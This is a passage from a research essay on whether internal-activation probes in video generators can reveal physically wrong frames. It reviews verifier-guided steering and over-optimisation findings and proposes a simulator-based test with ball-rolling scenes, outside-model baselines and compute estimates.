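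No one seems to have measured this in a video generator. Tang and colleagues used their verifier to steer a generator without changing its weights. They feared that pursuing a high score could push the latent into regions where the verifier is unreliable, so they limited the size of each push and steered only at noise levels on which they had trained the verifier. They also retrained Wan on pairs of clips in which one clip was rated higher for physics than the other. Its benchmark score fell from 0.569 to 0.558, mostly because the videos looked less natural, and they interpreted this as a sign of over-optimisation.

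Developers can train the generator with an outside critic and keep the probe for checking it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics*, have V-JEPA score several candidate videos for a prompt and use reinforcement learning to push the generator towards the ones with predictable motion. They also align the generator's internal features with V-JEPA's predictions, which changes the activations that a probe would read. A probe fitted before this training would therefore need refitting, and V-JEPA could no longer provide an independent check on the result.

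### A test on clips where frames and truth differ

There is a fairly direct way to test whether a readout can show that the frames are wrong, but nobody appears to have tried it on a large video generator. The test needs rollouts for which a correct answer exists, and it should score the readout only where the frames disagree with that answer.

1. Render simple scenes in a simulator, such as a ball that rolls at constant speed towards a box. Give the video model enough opening frames to fix the ball's speed, and let it generate the rest. Include scenes in which the ball leaves the frame or never existed.
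2. Record the activations during generation, along with the model's own estimate of the finished clip at each step.
3. Use a tracker and human checks to measure what the finished frames show, for example where the ball is one second after it should have come out. Compare this with the simulator.
4. Apply a probe that researchers trained on other scenes, and whose alarm threshold they set on rollouts with correct frames. It raises an alarm when its readout and the tracker's measurement differ by too much.
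5. Give the same clips to outside models that receive only the frames, including the opening ones. One could be V-JEPA 2, and another a network trained on finished clips with the same labels as the probe.

For the clips with wrong frames, the main score is how often the readout is closer to the simulator than to the frames. If the ball should be 40 centimetres from the box and the frames show it at 25, a readout of 37 follows the simulator and a readout of 27 follows the frames. Readouts that mostly follow the frames would not help a viewer spot the errors, either because the model has lost the correct state or because the probe is reading the picture that the model is about to draw.

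A readout would have to follow the simulator to show that the frames are wrong, but that would not be enough, because an outside model can also extrapolate from the opening frames, which already contain the ball's speed. The probe has to catch errors that outside models miss at the same false-alarm rate, or catch errors earlier in the run than a reader of the model's own estimate. It is most likely to have an advantage where extrapolating from the frames is hard, such as when several similar balls are behind one screen.

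The scenes need a single correct future, because if a ball could bounce either way, a valid alternative would count as an error. Alrasheed and colleagues point out the same problem with their own labels. The generator may also add something the simulator lacks, such as a hand that stops the ball, and the human checkers should remove those clips.

The compute required is manageable. With 200 wrong clips, a catch rate of 81 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. If 5 per cent of rollouts go wrong, collecting 200 wrong clips takes 4,000 rollouts. That is about a week on one graphics card at the 149 seconds per clip that Tang and colleagues report for CogVideoX-5B. Scenes with hidden objects go wrong much more often and would need far fewer rollouts. If the outside models do as well as the probe, a developer should prefer them, since they work on any generator's clips and need no access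 to its activations.
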